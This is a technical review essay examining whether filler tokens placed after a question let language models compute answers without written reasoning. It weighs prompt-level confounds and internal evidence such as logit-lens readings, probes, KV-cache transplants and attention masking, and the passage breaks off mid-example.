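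The ten solved examples are harder to rule out as the cause, because the model can learn the procedure from them without any instruction. Results for Qwen3-235B suggest that such examples matter a lot. At two of the filler lengths that Baherwani and colleagues tried, their 17 kinds of filler lowered its multiplication accuracy by an average of 1.8 and 2.3 points when the prompt had no examples, but raised it by an average of 3.0 and 2.9 points when the prompt had two.

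The two solved products probably show the model that the filler is neither part of the problem nor the start of the answer. They are unlikely to teach it to multiply, and the baseline prompt also has two examples, so the comparison controls for whatever multiplication they do teach. Showing the model how to treat the filler is an effect of the prompt, but it may also let the model compute over the filler instead of trying to interpret it. A further test could keep the filler in the examples and leave it out of the final question. If accuracy still rose, the examples would be responsible rather than the extra positions.

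### Moving the filler in front of the question

With the filler before the question, Opus 4.5's score rose by 1.6 points on one task and fell by 1.6 on the other, and both changes could easily be due to chance. With the same filler after the question, it scored 7.3 and 8.3 points higher, and both differences were close to four standard errors. Brauer and colleagues also found that only filler after the question helped.

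This counts against any explanation that depends on prompt length or the mere presence of the word "pause". It also fits the idea that the model works on the problem at the filler positions.

But moving the filler changes two things at once. It hides the question from the filler, and it also closes the gap between the question and the answer. A gap could help for reasons that involve no work on the problem. For example, when the answer comes straight after the question, the model may give too much weight to the last few digits it has read, and a stretch of filler might spread its attention more evenly over both numbers. To separate the two, a researcher needs arrangements that change only one of them:

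| Order of the prompt | Can the filler use the question? | Is there a gap before the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Question, filler, answer | Yes | Yes |
| Filler, question, answer | No | No |
| Question, filler, answer, with the filler blocked from the question | No | Yes |
| Question, filler, question again, answer | Yes | No |

Blocking the filler requires access to the model's internals. Qwen3-235B's gain remained in one setting where Baherwani and colleagues did this. Anyone can try the last arrangement, with the filler between two copies of the question, on a commercial model. Repeating a question can raise accuracy by itself, so the fair comparison is a prompt with the filler first and then the question twice. Both prompts contain the same tokens and have the same text just before the answer, but the model can use the question while processing the filler only if a copy of the question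 comes first.

### Seventeen kinds of filler

If the filler only provides room, its content shouldn't matter much. Baherwani and colleagues tested number sequences (such as primes, Fibonacci numbers and the digits of pi), lists of words (such as animals, colours and US states), and strings with little or no meaning, such as dots and random characters. They cut each sequence to about the same number of tokens.

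Random numbers and the digits of pi, used as filler, lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no examples but raised it when there were ten. After a question about the product of two numbers, a row of more numbers looks like part of the problem or an attempt at the answer, and the examples show that it is neither. That would explain why the harm goes away, but not why the fillers that did worst without examples were among the best with them.

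Training also changed which fillers helped Qwen3-235B. Placeholder Latin ("lorem ipsum") and the NATO alphabet ("alpha bravo charlie") had raised its score by 3.5 and 2.9 points. After the researchers trained it on multiplication, the same fillers lowered its score by 1.6 and 1.7 points, while counting and dots helped most, raising it by 2.0 and 1.7 points.

The kind of filler matters much less for Opus 4.5. With ten examples, almost every kind helped it and none took it below the baseline, though random characters helped only on arithmetic. Fruits, dots and square numbers have little meaning in common, so a cue in the words themselves is a poor explanation for this model's improvement. The gap and the examples could still explain it, because every kind of filler comes with both.

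### Does dependence on content favour computation?

Baherwani and colleagues propose three criteria for invisible reasoning: accuracy improves with filler, the improvement depends on the filler's content, and different models do best with different fillers. They take content dependence to mean that some tokens' hidden states suit computation better than others'. But they also write that this criterion measures whether the tokens act as procedural cues. If so, a positive result isn't evidence of computation without further argument.

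To quantify content dependence, they use the coefficient of variation,

CV = SD of the gains across fillers / |mean gain|.

They interpret a low ratio as a sign that the extra computation matters, whichever tokens are used, and a high ratio as a sign that the particular tokens matter. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication with ten examples, the ratio was 0.2 at one filler length (0.5 / 2.1) and 1.4 at another (1.2 / 0.8).

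The coefficient of variation (CV) has two weaknesses. It becomes very large when the mean gain is close to zero, which is why the researchers disregard a value of 7.4 for prompts with 20 examples. We should also disregard the value of 5.5 for prompts without examples. The mean gain there is 0.9 points, and its standard error is about 1.3, because the gains from the 17 fillers have a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The CV also includes measurement error. The paper's margin of error for Qwen3-235B's baseline with ten examples is half a point. If the filler scores are equally precise, 17 fillers with exactly the same effect would still differ by about half a point, which is all the variation observed where the CV is 0.2.

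Even a perfect measure of content dependence would only weakly separate the explanations:

| Finding | If the model computes over the filler | If the filler's wording is a cue | If the gap is what helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fillers help equally | Expected | Surprising | Expected |
| Some fillers help far more | Possible | Expected | Somewhat surprising |
| Models differ in which fillers help | Possible | Possible | Possible |

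Large differences between fillers are compatible with computation, but they are more likely under cueing. If their probability is, say, 90% under cueing and 50% under computation, observing them shifts the odds toward cueing by a factor of 1.8. This shift is small, but the criterion assumes a shift toward computation.

The criterion about differences between models is no stronger. Baherwani and colleagues argue that if different fillers work best for different models, the benefit can't come from the filler's meaning, but two models can react differently to the same words. For example, a list of animals helped Qwen3-235B on a task about computer code but made Qwen3.5-397B, from the same company, stop giving short answers altogether.

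That code task asks how many variables a short program assigns a value to, and animals helped Qwen3-235B there much more than Fibonacci numbers did. The model kept most of the benefit of 100 tokens of animals when it was given 50 tokens of animals followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers. In the reverse order, it did worse than with Fibonacci numbers alone. If each token separately added room for useful computation, both mixtures should score between animals alone and Fibonacci numbers alone. The opening tokens may instead act as a cue that sets how the model treats everything after them. The result is also consistent with computation in which later positions build on earlier ones.

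A training experiment in the same paper gives a clearer case of a cue. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B to answer two school mathematics questions in one reply, with a stretch of writing for each. They rewarded it for the second answer and penalised it if the first stretch contained anything relevant to the second question. The trained model got 96.5% of the second answers right. Deleting the first stretch lowered this to 94.4%, but putting one random token in its place fully restored the score. The model had therefore learned to depend on having some text there, not on useful work hidden in it. A model that has seen ten examples with filler might come to depend on filler in the same way, though ten examples have a far weaker effect than training.

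### Words that lean toward an answer

Tokens that look irrelevant can also favour a particular answer. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*, had two models with seven billion parameters continue sentences about famous people and places. Given "A student listened to Einstein's lecture, and", a model might write "he learned the theory of" and then "relativity". The researchers had GPT-5.2 rephrase the middle part, for instance as "he studied the principle of", and measured how much less likely the last word became.

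In Llama 2, the log-odds of the answer fell in every case, and in 82% of cases they fell by more than 1. A version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was less sensitive, and in 53% of cases its log-odds fell by more than 1. The researchers then replaced Einstein with an unknown person, so that nothing in the prompt pointed to relativity. The original wording still raised Llama 2's log-odds for the old answer by an average of 2.24 compared with the rephrased wording, enough to raise a probability from 0.7% to about 6%.

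Common phrases explain the effect of such words more simply than Huang and colleagues' suggestion that a model may choose them intentionally, to help itself reach the answer. "The theory of relativity" is a more common phrase than "the principle of relativity", so "theory of" helps predict the next word. In another of their cases, the original wording ends in "the Houses of", the rephrased wording ends in "the UK", and the answer is "Parliament". Huang and colleagues kept only continuations that had led to the expected answer but did not filter the rephrased versions this way, so some fall was likely from the start. Their sample is also small, since every percentage they report is a multiple of one seventeenth.

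On most tasks, fixed filler can't raise accuracy by making particular answers more likely. The same row of dots comes before every answer, so it can't favour one eight-digit product after one question and a different product after the next. It could raise accuracy where only a few answers are possible. On the task of counting variables, a random guess would apparently be right 20% of the time, and all 17 fillers improved Qwen3-235B's score. If small counts are common in that dataset and filler makes the model favour small numbers, accuracy would rise even if the model read the code no better. A researcher could check this by looking at whether the wrong answers also become smaller, or by making every count equally common.

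### Replies in the wrong form

Scoring programs expect a reply in a certain form, and filler can change the form. Qwen3.5-397B is an extreme case. On the researchers' own machines, it got 90.6% on multiplication with ten examples and no filler. With filler, its score changed as follows:

| Filler | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | +1.5 |
| Dots | +1.4 |
| Counting | −1.4 |
| Prime numbers | −10.0 |
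| Alphabet | −16.3 |
| "Pause" | −78.9 |
| US states | −89.7 |
| Animals | −90.6 |

The word that raised Opus 4.5's score by nine points lowered this model's score by 79. The largest drops came with overlong replies. When Baherwani and colleagues mixed animals into the Fibonacci numbers, 25% animals was enough to make replies so long that the server timed out.

This model's 0% score without solved examples is probably a format failure too. Adding ten solved examples raised the score to 90.6%, and ten examples can hardly teach four-digit multiplication. The paper instead treats the 0% as a case where the model can't solve the task.

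Nobody would mistake a fall to zero for a subtle change in reasoning. A small improvement in format is easier to miss. If the program rejects badly formed replies, then

measured accuracy = share of replies in the right form × accuracy among those replies.

Filler can raise measured accuracy without improving the model's arithmetic if it makes more replies fit the form the scorer accepts. Suppose 95% of replies have the right form without filler, and 75% of those are correct. Measured accuracy is then about 71%. If filler raises the share with the right form to 100%, and 75% of those are still correct, accuracy rises to 75%. Prefilling "Answer:" makes formatting failures rarer, and reporting the share of rejected replies in every condition shows whether any remain. Multiple-choice studies can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities of the option letters, as Jang and colleagues did.

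The way a company runs a model can matter as much as the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues reached most of their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies that host them, and Qwen3.5-397B scored almost nine points higher there than on the researchers' own machines. Because they couldn't control the hosts' settings, they use their results to show the effect of filler within each model, not to rank the models. Comparing results within a model still requires the settings to be the same with and without filler. If the share of requests reaching a configuration that scores nine points higher were 10 percentage points larger with filler, accuracy would rise by 0.9 points. This is too little to explain the large gains, but it's about the size of some small ones. Sending both kinds of prompt to a single host in random order would remove this risk.

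### Throwing out replies that contain reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning even when told not to. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, a small Qwen model trained to reason in writing still produced about 575 reasoning tokens on average under such an instruction, while a version without that training averaged about 24. Baherwani and colleagues discarded such replies and acknowledge that this can inflate accuracy by removing the harder problems.

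Their results for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic show how large the effect can be. All three conditions used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

| Condition | Replies with written reasoning | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the numbers itself | 61.1% | 67.4% |
| The same, with twice as many solved examples | 0.2% | 58.3% |
| The researchers prefill the numbers and "Answer:" | 0.3% | 57.0% |

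The baseline without filler was 45.8%, so the apparent gain is 21.6 points when the model writes the numbers and 11.2 when the researchers prefill them. Little of this difference seems to come from the model writing the numbers itself. In the middle row, the model still wrote them but almost never reasoned, and it scored only 1.3 points higher than with prefilling. So selection seems to have nearly doubled the apparent gain.

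We can also estimate how much harder the discarded problems were. The 67.4% comes from about 389 problems, of which the model got about 262 right. If filler works equally well whether the model writes it or receives it, the model should get about 570 of all 1,000 problems right, as it did with prefilling. That leaves 308 correct answers among the 611 discarded problems, or 50%.

The same issue affects Claude Opus 4.6's arithmetic gain, from 61.7% to 91.7%, because its provider doesn't allow prefilling. The score with filler is based on only about 80 problems, while the score without it is based on about 410, judging by the error margin. The two scores therefore come from different sets of problems, and we can't tell how much of the 30-point difference comes from the filler. When the researchers doubled the number of solved examples, the share of replies with reasoning fell from 90% to 68%,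 and accuracy fell from 90.7% to 80.8%.

The 80.8% reflects about 257 correct answers out of the 318 that remained, so Opus 4.6's accuracy without written reasoning on all 1,000 problems could be anywhere from 26%, if it would have got every discarded problem wrong, to 94%, if it would have got them all right. Its multiplication results are much more trustworthy, because their margins of error match a full set of 1,000 problems both with and without filler. Filler raised its multiplication accuracy from 65.7% to 72.8%. GPT-5.2 gained 3.0 points on arithmetic with filler, but that score seems to come from only about half of the problems. On multiplication, where no replies seem to be missing, it lost 2.3 points.

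When prefilling is impossible, a researcher can at least compare only the problems that have a valid answer in both conditions. If Opus 4.6 already solved 88% of those problems without filler, a score of 92% with filler would look much less dramatic.

Brauer and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with Kimi K2.5, which wrote its own filler in 71% of the attempts where they asked it to. On those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. If every other attempt had failed, overall accuracy would be about 28% with dots and 33% with counting, so only counting would still show a gain. So many failures are unlikely, since the same model also improved a lot when the researchers supplied the filler.

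### The last line of a written solution

The text just before an answer can also mislead researchers who study written reasoning. To find out which steps of a chain of thought matter, they often corrupt some of them, give the model the altered chain, and measure how far accuracy falls. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) argues that such tests often measure where the answer is written.

He used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose worked solutions usually end with a sentence like "The answer is 24." To corrupt a step, he swapped operations such as plus and minus and increased numbers by one. He then repeated the test after replacing the final answer sentence with a placeholder and leaving the rest of the solution as it was. These are the scores of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model:

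| Solution given to the model | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer sentence | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 21.0% |
| Without it | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 92.0% |

Replacing one sentence reduced the damage from 76 points to 4, so the model had mostly been copying the stated answer. The first row therefore doesn't show that all the important reasoning happens at the end. On another set of problems, where the solutions don't restate the answer at the end, the beginning was the sensitive part. Corrupting the first third lowered the score of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini from 80.0% to 3.3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70.0%.

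Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer sentence separately.

| Reasoning | Answer sentence | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

He concludes that the answer sentence matters far more than the reasoning. This is true overall, but when the answer sentence was wrong, correct reasoning still raised accuracy by 38 points in one model and 31 in the other. When the sentence was correct, the models hardly needed the reasoning, so this kind of test can't detect whether they could have used it.

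Larger models seem harder to mislead, though some of the difference may come from the prompt's wording. Given correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer every time and Mistral-7B 98% of the time, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. But the two smaller models received a more strongly worded wrong answer than the two larger ones.

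The wording of the placeholder also affected accuracy. In one version, the solution ended with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign, and its accuracy was 6%. Corrupting the last third of the solution, including the placeholder, raised accuracy to 16%. With the more neutral "The calculation above gives the result.", accuracy on intact solutions was 27%. Researchers who need a neutral text to compare with filler face the same risk, because a sentence that seems empty to them may still affect the model's answers.

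Garcia recommends three controls for any study that corrupts written reasoning:

- Ask the question without the chain of thought. If the model does about as well, it doesn't need the chain, and its indifference to corrupted steps means little. Qwen 2.5-3B got only 6% on GSM8K this way, so it did rely on the solutions.
- Record where the answer appears in the chain, and check whether the result changes when that text is removed.
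- Corrupt the beginning, the middle and the end separately, so that one sensitive position can't pass for a general finding.

His experiments show how much a model's answer can depend on the text right before it, although they don't involve filler, and a row of dots has no answer to copy. Filler after the question always changes the text right before the answer. Putting the same fixed phrase right before the answer in both the filler and baseline prompts would hold the last few words constant. "Answer:" already does this to a small extent, since it comes last in both prompts.

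## What do measurements inside the model show?

Changing the prompt can't fully separate a model that computes over filler from one that benefits from the gap or from the solved examples. With open models, researchers can also read the hidden states at the filler positions and alter them. They mainly use four methods:

| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
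| Logit lens | Turns a hidden state into token scores, as if it were the final one | The state holds a value in nearly the form the model would use to write it |
| Probe | Trains a classifier to predict a value from hidden states | The state contains enough information to work out the value |
| Activation patching | Replaces states in one run with states from another | The answer depends on those states |
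| Attention masking | Stops some positions from drawing on others | The answer, or the gain from filler, depends on the blocked route |

The lens and the probe can show that an intermediate result is present but not that the answer depends on it, so a claim of implicit reasoning also needs evidence from patching or masking.

### Reading values with the logit lens

The logit lens takes the last step of a forward pass, which turns the final hidden state into token scores, and applies it to a state from an earlier layer. For the state h at layer l and position t,

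scores = W · norm(h at layer l, position t),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling of the state and W is its own output matrix. If the highest-scoring number at some layer above the third dot is 77, and 77 is a number that the model needs for the sum, the lens has found an intermediate value. The researcher trains nothing, so the method can't pick up the right answers from training labels.

Brauer and colleagues applied the lens to DeepSeek V3 as it added two atomic numbers after a row of ten dots. The first number was most readable at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer when the model answered correctly. It was missing when the model answered wrongly, though both numbers were still readable.

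They also pooled the scores over the second half of the layers and all filler positions, after subtracting each token's average across questions. The table shows how often the right values were among the two top-ranked numbers.

| Model and outcome | Both atomic numbers | Their sum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, right answer | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V3, wrong answer | 55.4% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2, right answer | 72.4% | 11.2% |
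| Kimi K2, wrong answer | 81.8% | 0.7% |

The atomic numbers are easier to find when the answer is wrong because the sum doesn't compete with them for the top two places. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model usually recalls the facts and fails to add them. That is plausible, but the contrast in the last column partly reflects which answer the model is about to write. Its late layers are likely to favour 112 when it is about to write 112, however it reached that answer, and should favour 109 when it is about to write 109. The two atomic numbers are better evidence because the model never writes them.

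Chance can't produce these readings. When the researchers compared each question with the tokens decoded from a different question, the match rate fell to about 1%. Copying from the prompt is a more serious alternative, and the systems of equations help rule it out. In the example where bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21 and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29, the values at each step would be found among the top two numbers at these rates:

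| Value | Source | Among the top two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Given in the prompt | 2% |
| 100 | Computed (2 × 50) | 11% |
| 79 | Computed (cad) | 82% |
| 158 | Computed (2 × 79) | 61% |
| 129 | The final answer | 22% |

If the filler positions only echoed the prompt, the given value should be the easiest to find, but it was the hardest.

The lens recovered both atomic numbers in 35% of cases. Brauer and colleagues raised this to 82%, one of the paper's headline figures, by giving the 50 top-ranked tokens to a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asking it which numbers DeepSeek V3 was using. But the list often includes the elements' names, which are in the question, and Sonnet can supply the atomic numbers from those names. When the researchers replaced the two true numbers in the list with random ones, Sonnet still recovered both in 39% of cases. The 35% is therefore the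 safer measure of what the lens finds by itself.

The lens also shows that, without filler, DeepSeek V3 works through the whole chain of equations at the answer position, with the earlier values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With 25 filler dots, the same values appear at the same relative depths but are spread across the dots. In written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it.

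This is consistent with the idea that the chain already fits within a single pass and the dots only give that pass more positions for computation. Brauer and colleagues caution that the comparison is visual and covers only one task.

### What a trained probe adds

The logit lens can miss a value that the model stores in a form unlike its output. A probe is more flexible. The researcher records hidden states for many questions, labels each with the value of interest, and trains a classifier on some of them. A linear probe computes

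scores = A·h + b

and picks the value with the highest score, where the training sets A and b. The researcher then tests it on questions it hasn't seen.

A probe's flexibility is also a weakness, because the probe can find information that the model never uses. It can even do part of the computation itself. If a hidden state represents 77 and 35 separately, a linear probe may learn to output their sum even though the model hasn't added them.

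Baherwani and colleagues trained probes to predict the number of variables in a short program from Qwen3-235B's hidden states, averaged over the filler. Chance accuracy was 20%.

| Layer | No filler | Fibonacci numbers | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 15 | 48.7% | 50.0% | 59.3% |
| 45 | 41.3% | 51.3% | 60.7% |
| 75 | 56.0% | 54.7% | 70.0% |
| 90 | 48.0% | 44.7% | 69.3% |

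The first row is a useful check. The probe performs at chance there, as it should, because fixed filler carries no information about the question until the model combines it with information from the preceding text.

Every number in the paper's probe results is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests a test set of 150 questions and a standard error of about four points. On that estimate, the probe score at layer 75 is nearly three standard errors higher with animals as filler than with Fibonacci numbers, and the score with Fibonacci numbers is level with the score without filler.

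Animals also raised the model's accuracy on this task by much more than Fibonacci numbers did. When a model gets more answers right, the right answer tends to be easier to decode from its hidden states, wherever the model computed it. Since the probe predicts the final count, it can't show whether the model took any intermediate steps.

### Transplanting filler from one question to another

To find out whether the answer depends on the filler states, Brauer and colleagues moved them between questions. At each layer, every position provides later positions with a key, which affects how much attention they pay to it, and a value, which is the information they receive. The program keeps both in a store called the KV cache. A transplant has four steps:

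1. Run a donor question, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 40?" (35 + 40 = 75), and save the keys and values at the filler positions.
2. Run a target question with the same second number, such as "What is the atomic number of silicon plus 40?" (14 + 40 = 54).
3. Replace the target's keys and values at the filler positions with the donor's, and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
4. Check how probable the donor's answer, 75, has become.

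Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens. In 13% of pairs it ranked first, so the model answered the donor question instead of the target question. This happened in 22% of the pairs where the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly.

This is strong evidence because the pairs are matched. Both runs have the same number of dots, the same solved examples and the same instruction. If the dots only cued the model to take care, or only separated the question from the answer, their states would have the same effect in both runs, and exchanging them would not make 75 more likely. The filler states must therefore contain something specific to the question about Mozart. Because both questions include the 40, that information must come from the fact about Mozart, or from a total that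 includes it.

The result for systems of equations extends this to values that the model computes rather than recalls. The researchers used 409 pairs with the same arithmetic but different middle values, and the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15.

In 87% of the pairs, the model didn't give the donor's answer. A large rise in rank can also be a small rise in probability, since a token at rank 11 has a probability of at most 1/11, or 9%, and usually far less. The filler may be a minor route for the information, or a major route that competes with what the answer position takes directly from the target question.

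Attention measurements fit the second possibility somewhat better. In one middle layer of DeepSeek V3, adding filler cut the answer position's attention to the question from 15.8% to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the filler instead. But attention shows only where a position draws information from, not how much that information affects the answer.

Some transplants also just damage the computation. On the systems of equations, they changed the answer in 34.7% of pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4%, so in about 28% the model switched to some other number. Any foreign state could cause such a switch, so the informative result is the increase in how often the model gives the donor's answer.

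Dependence on the filler also doesn't prove that the filler helped. Once a model has shifted its attention from the question to the dots, removing or replacing the dots' content will disturb the answer, even if the model would have done equally well by attending to the question directly. The transplants show that question-specific content in the filler affects the answer. To attribute the gain in accuracy to that content, a researcher has to remove it and check whether the gain disappears.

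### Transplanting only some of the dots

Under the logit lens, the two atomic numbers appeared at different dots. Brauer and colleagues tested whether those locations matter by transplanting only some of the 53 filler positions in prompts with 50 dots. This time each pair of questions shared one element. For example, if carbon plus neon (6 + 10) is the target and silicon plus neon (14 + 10) is the donor, only the first number differs, and the donor's answer is 24.

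| Number that differs | Positions transplanted | Places gained by the donor's answer | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 where the lens finds it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 where the lens finds it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

For the first number, transplanting 12 of the 53 positions gave 93% of the gain in rank from transplanting all of them, while transplanting the other 41 did little. This suggests that the model uses the values found by the lens. If they were by-products that the model ignores, there would be no reason for those 12 positions to matter more than the rest.

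A weaker interpretation is still possible. The lens may find numbers most easily at the positions the model attends to most, where a transplant would have more effect whatever they contained. The two sets of positions may also overlap, since the lens could find both numbers at the same position. A useful further test would change only the first number and transplant only the positions where the lens finds the second number but not the first. If location matters as claimed, this transplant should have very little effect.

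Full swaps were also rare. Of 405 pairs that differed in the first number, about 30 swapped fully when all the filler was transplanted and about 18 when the 12 positions were. Most of the evidence comes from changes in rank.

### Patching one kind of filler into another

Baherwani and colleagues also used activation patching, but to answer a different question. They kept the problem the same and changed the filler. While Qwen3-235B counted variables with Fibonacci numbers as filler, they replaced its hidden states at one layer with those from a run with animals. They measured

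recovery = (patched accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy) / (animals accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy),

so 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it restored the full advantage of animals.

| Layer patched | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.06 |

They conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers. But high recovery at layer 0 is nearly automatic, because replacing the states there for the whole filler amounts to giving the model animals instead of Fibonacci numbers, and the later layers then process the animals as usual. The drop in recovery between layers 30 and 70 is more informative. Patching at layer 70 doesn't help, which suggests that the useful information from the filler has already reached the answer position by then.

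Because both runs contain the same question, this experiment can't show that the filler holds anything specific to that question. A general cue carried by the animal names would give the same pattern. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that early states may steer later computation without containing the useful result. The transplants in DeepSeek V3 are stronger evidence on this point because they hold the filler constant and vary the question.

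### Blocking the filler from the question

Attention masking tests whether the gain from filler requires the filler to use the question. When position i draws on earlier positions, the model gives each earlier position j a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight on j = exp(s on j) / Σ exp(s on each earlier position).

Researchers can block attention from one position to another by setting the attention score to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. If the filler can't attend to the question or anything else before it, its hidden states are the same for every question. The answer position can still attend to both the question and the filler.

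Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication, with counting as the filler and no solved examples. Accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with it, and 60.7% when the filler couldn't draw on any of the earlier text. The gain in that last case can't come from working out the product during the filler, because the filler had no access to the numbers being multiplied.

A gain of 3.6 points on 1,000 problems is only about 1.6 standard errors if we ignore the pairing of the problems, so this comparison alone would be a thin basis for any conclusion. But the log-probability of the right answer rose by 0.630 with ordinary filler and by 0.641 with blocked filler. Either way, the right answer became about 1.9 times as probable on average. A second set of runs, with a lower baseline, also shows larger gains:

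| What the filler couldn't draw on | No filler | Ordinary filler | Blocked filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| Any earlier text | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| The system prompt | 40.2% | 48.7% | 47.9% |
| Other filler tokens | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.1% |

When the researchers blocked only the question, 7.4 points of the 8.3-point gain remained. A small gain also remained in prompts with ten solved examples and random numbers as filler. Accuracy there rose from 63.9% to 67.0% with ordinary filler and to 67.5% with the question blocked.

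The third column also shows how noisy the runs are, with four results for the same condition ranging from 47.2% to 50.8%. Baherwani and colleagues interpret the 2.7-point drop in the last row as a sign that filler tokens build on each other, but that drop is smaller than the 3.6-point spread among these four results.

### How both results can hold

The transplants show that filler can carry question-specific content that affects the answer, and the masks show that filler can help without any. These findings don't contradict each other, partly because they come from quite different cases:

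| | Transplants | Masks |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Brauer and colleagues | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Model | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3-235B |
| Task | Sums with recalled facts, systems of equations | Four-digit multiplication |
| Solved examples | Five | None in the main result |
| Gain from filler | 3 to 30 points | About 4 to 9 points |

DeepSeek V3 may compute over filler, while Qwen3-235B may benefit mostly from something more general. Results from a related model weakly support this. The largest Qwen 3 model that Brauer and colleagues tested gained little or nothing from filler on tasks where DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 improved. Multiplication may also be hard for any model to spread over filler, because adding the partial products involves a long series of carries.

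Both findings could be true of one model on the same task. A transplant tests whether the model uses the filler's content when it is available, while a mask tests whether the gain survives without that content. A model might rely on the filler when it can and otherwise work directly from the question, with little loss either way.

We can split the gain into two parts:

total gain = gain with the question blocked + gain that requires access to the question.

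For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the first part accounts for 3.4 of 3.6 points in one comparison and 7.4 of 8.3 in another. Nobody has reported this split for DeepSeek V3. If a general effect also added four to eight points there, it could explain the whole gain on sums of two atomic numbers but would leave more than 20 of the 30 points on systems of equations unexplained. The size of the effect in DeepSeek V3 is a guess, but the model's weights are public, so researchers could measure it by running the mask on the systems of equations.

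### A shift that is the same for every question

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, describe one way in which filler tokens could improve an answer even when they can't draw on the question. When they inserted long rows of characters such as slashes, six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters did slightly better on two sets of competition mathematics problems. On the larger set, MATH-500, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 points, averaged over five runs.

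Their explanation starts from the fact that attention weights add up to one. If 100 slashes each take 0.1% of the attention, the real text keeps only 90% of its former weight. The slashes are all alike, so what they contribute is nearly the same vector each time. The output of attention becomes

new output = λ · old output + constant shift,

with λ = 0.9 in this example. The result then passes to the next part of the layer, a small network (the MLP) that processes each position separately. Many of the activations in that network are close to zero. Shi and colleagues found that after the change, fewer activations in the first layer were near zero and more were large.

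They also argue mathematically that the scaling must increase the spread of the network's inputs. Their formula for the change in variance has the form

2·Cov·Δλ + Var·(Δλ)²,

where Δλ is the change in scale. The second term is always positive, but for a small Δλ the first term is larger and can be negative. With Cov = 1, Var = 1 and Δλ = −0.1, the variance falls by 0.19. The measured distributions are therefore better evidence than the derivation.

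To test the idea, Shi and colleagues left out the slashes and instead used their Activation Redistribution Module (ARM), which pushes near-zero activations in the first layer away from zero by random amounts.

| Model and test | Unchanged | With meaningless tokens | With ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
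| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and these AIME scores match counts out of 90, which is consistent with three attempts at each question. If so, the improvements on AIME are only one or two more correct answers out of 90. One point on MATH-500 is five problems. ARM also improved scores on most of the other tests, so some real effect is likely, but it's small.

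Even a solid gain from ARM wouldn't prove that filler works the same way, because different changes can raise the same score. A control that moved other activations by the same amount, or moved near-zero activations in a later layer, would show whether the gain depends on moving the near-zero activations in the first layer.

The experiments also differ from the filler studies. The slashes came before the question, where filler didn't help Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek V3. The models also wrote out their solutions, so the slashes may have changed what they wrote. The same arithmetic applies to filler after the question, but only at later positions such as the answer slot, because the question's own states are already fixed. Blocked filler would scale down the question's contribution at those positions and add a nearly constant shift. This could plausibly explain the gain that survived masking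 in Qwen3-235B, though nobody has tested it. It can't explain the transplant results, because a shift that is the same for every question wouldn't favour one donor's answer.

### Steps or shortcuts in mental arithmetic

The existence of an intermediate value doesn't settle how a model gets its answers in general. Two earlier studies concluded that models answering without written reasoning mostly skip the steps. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, used short chains of additions and subtractions such as

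E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1,

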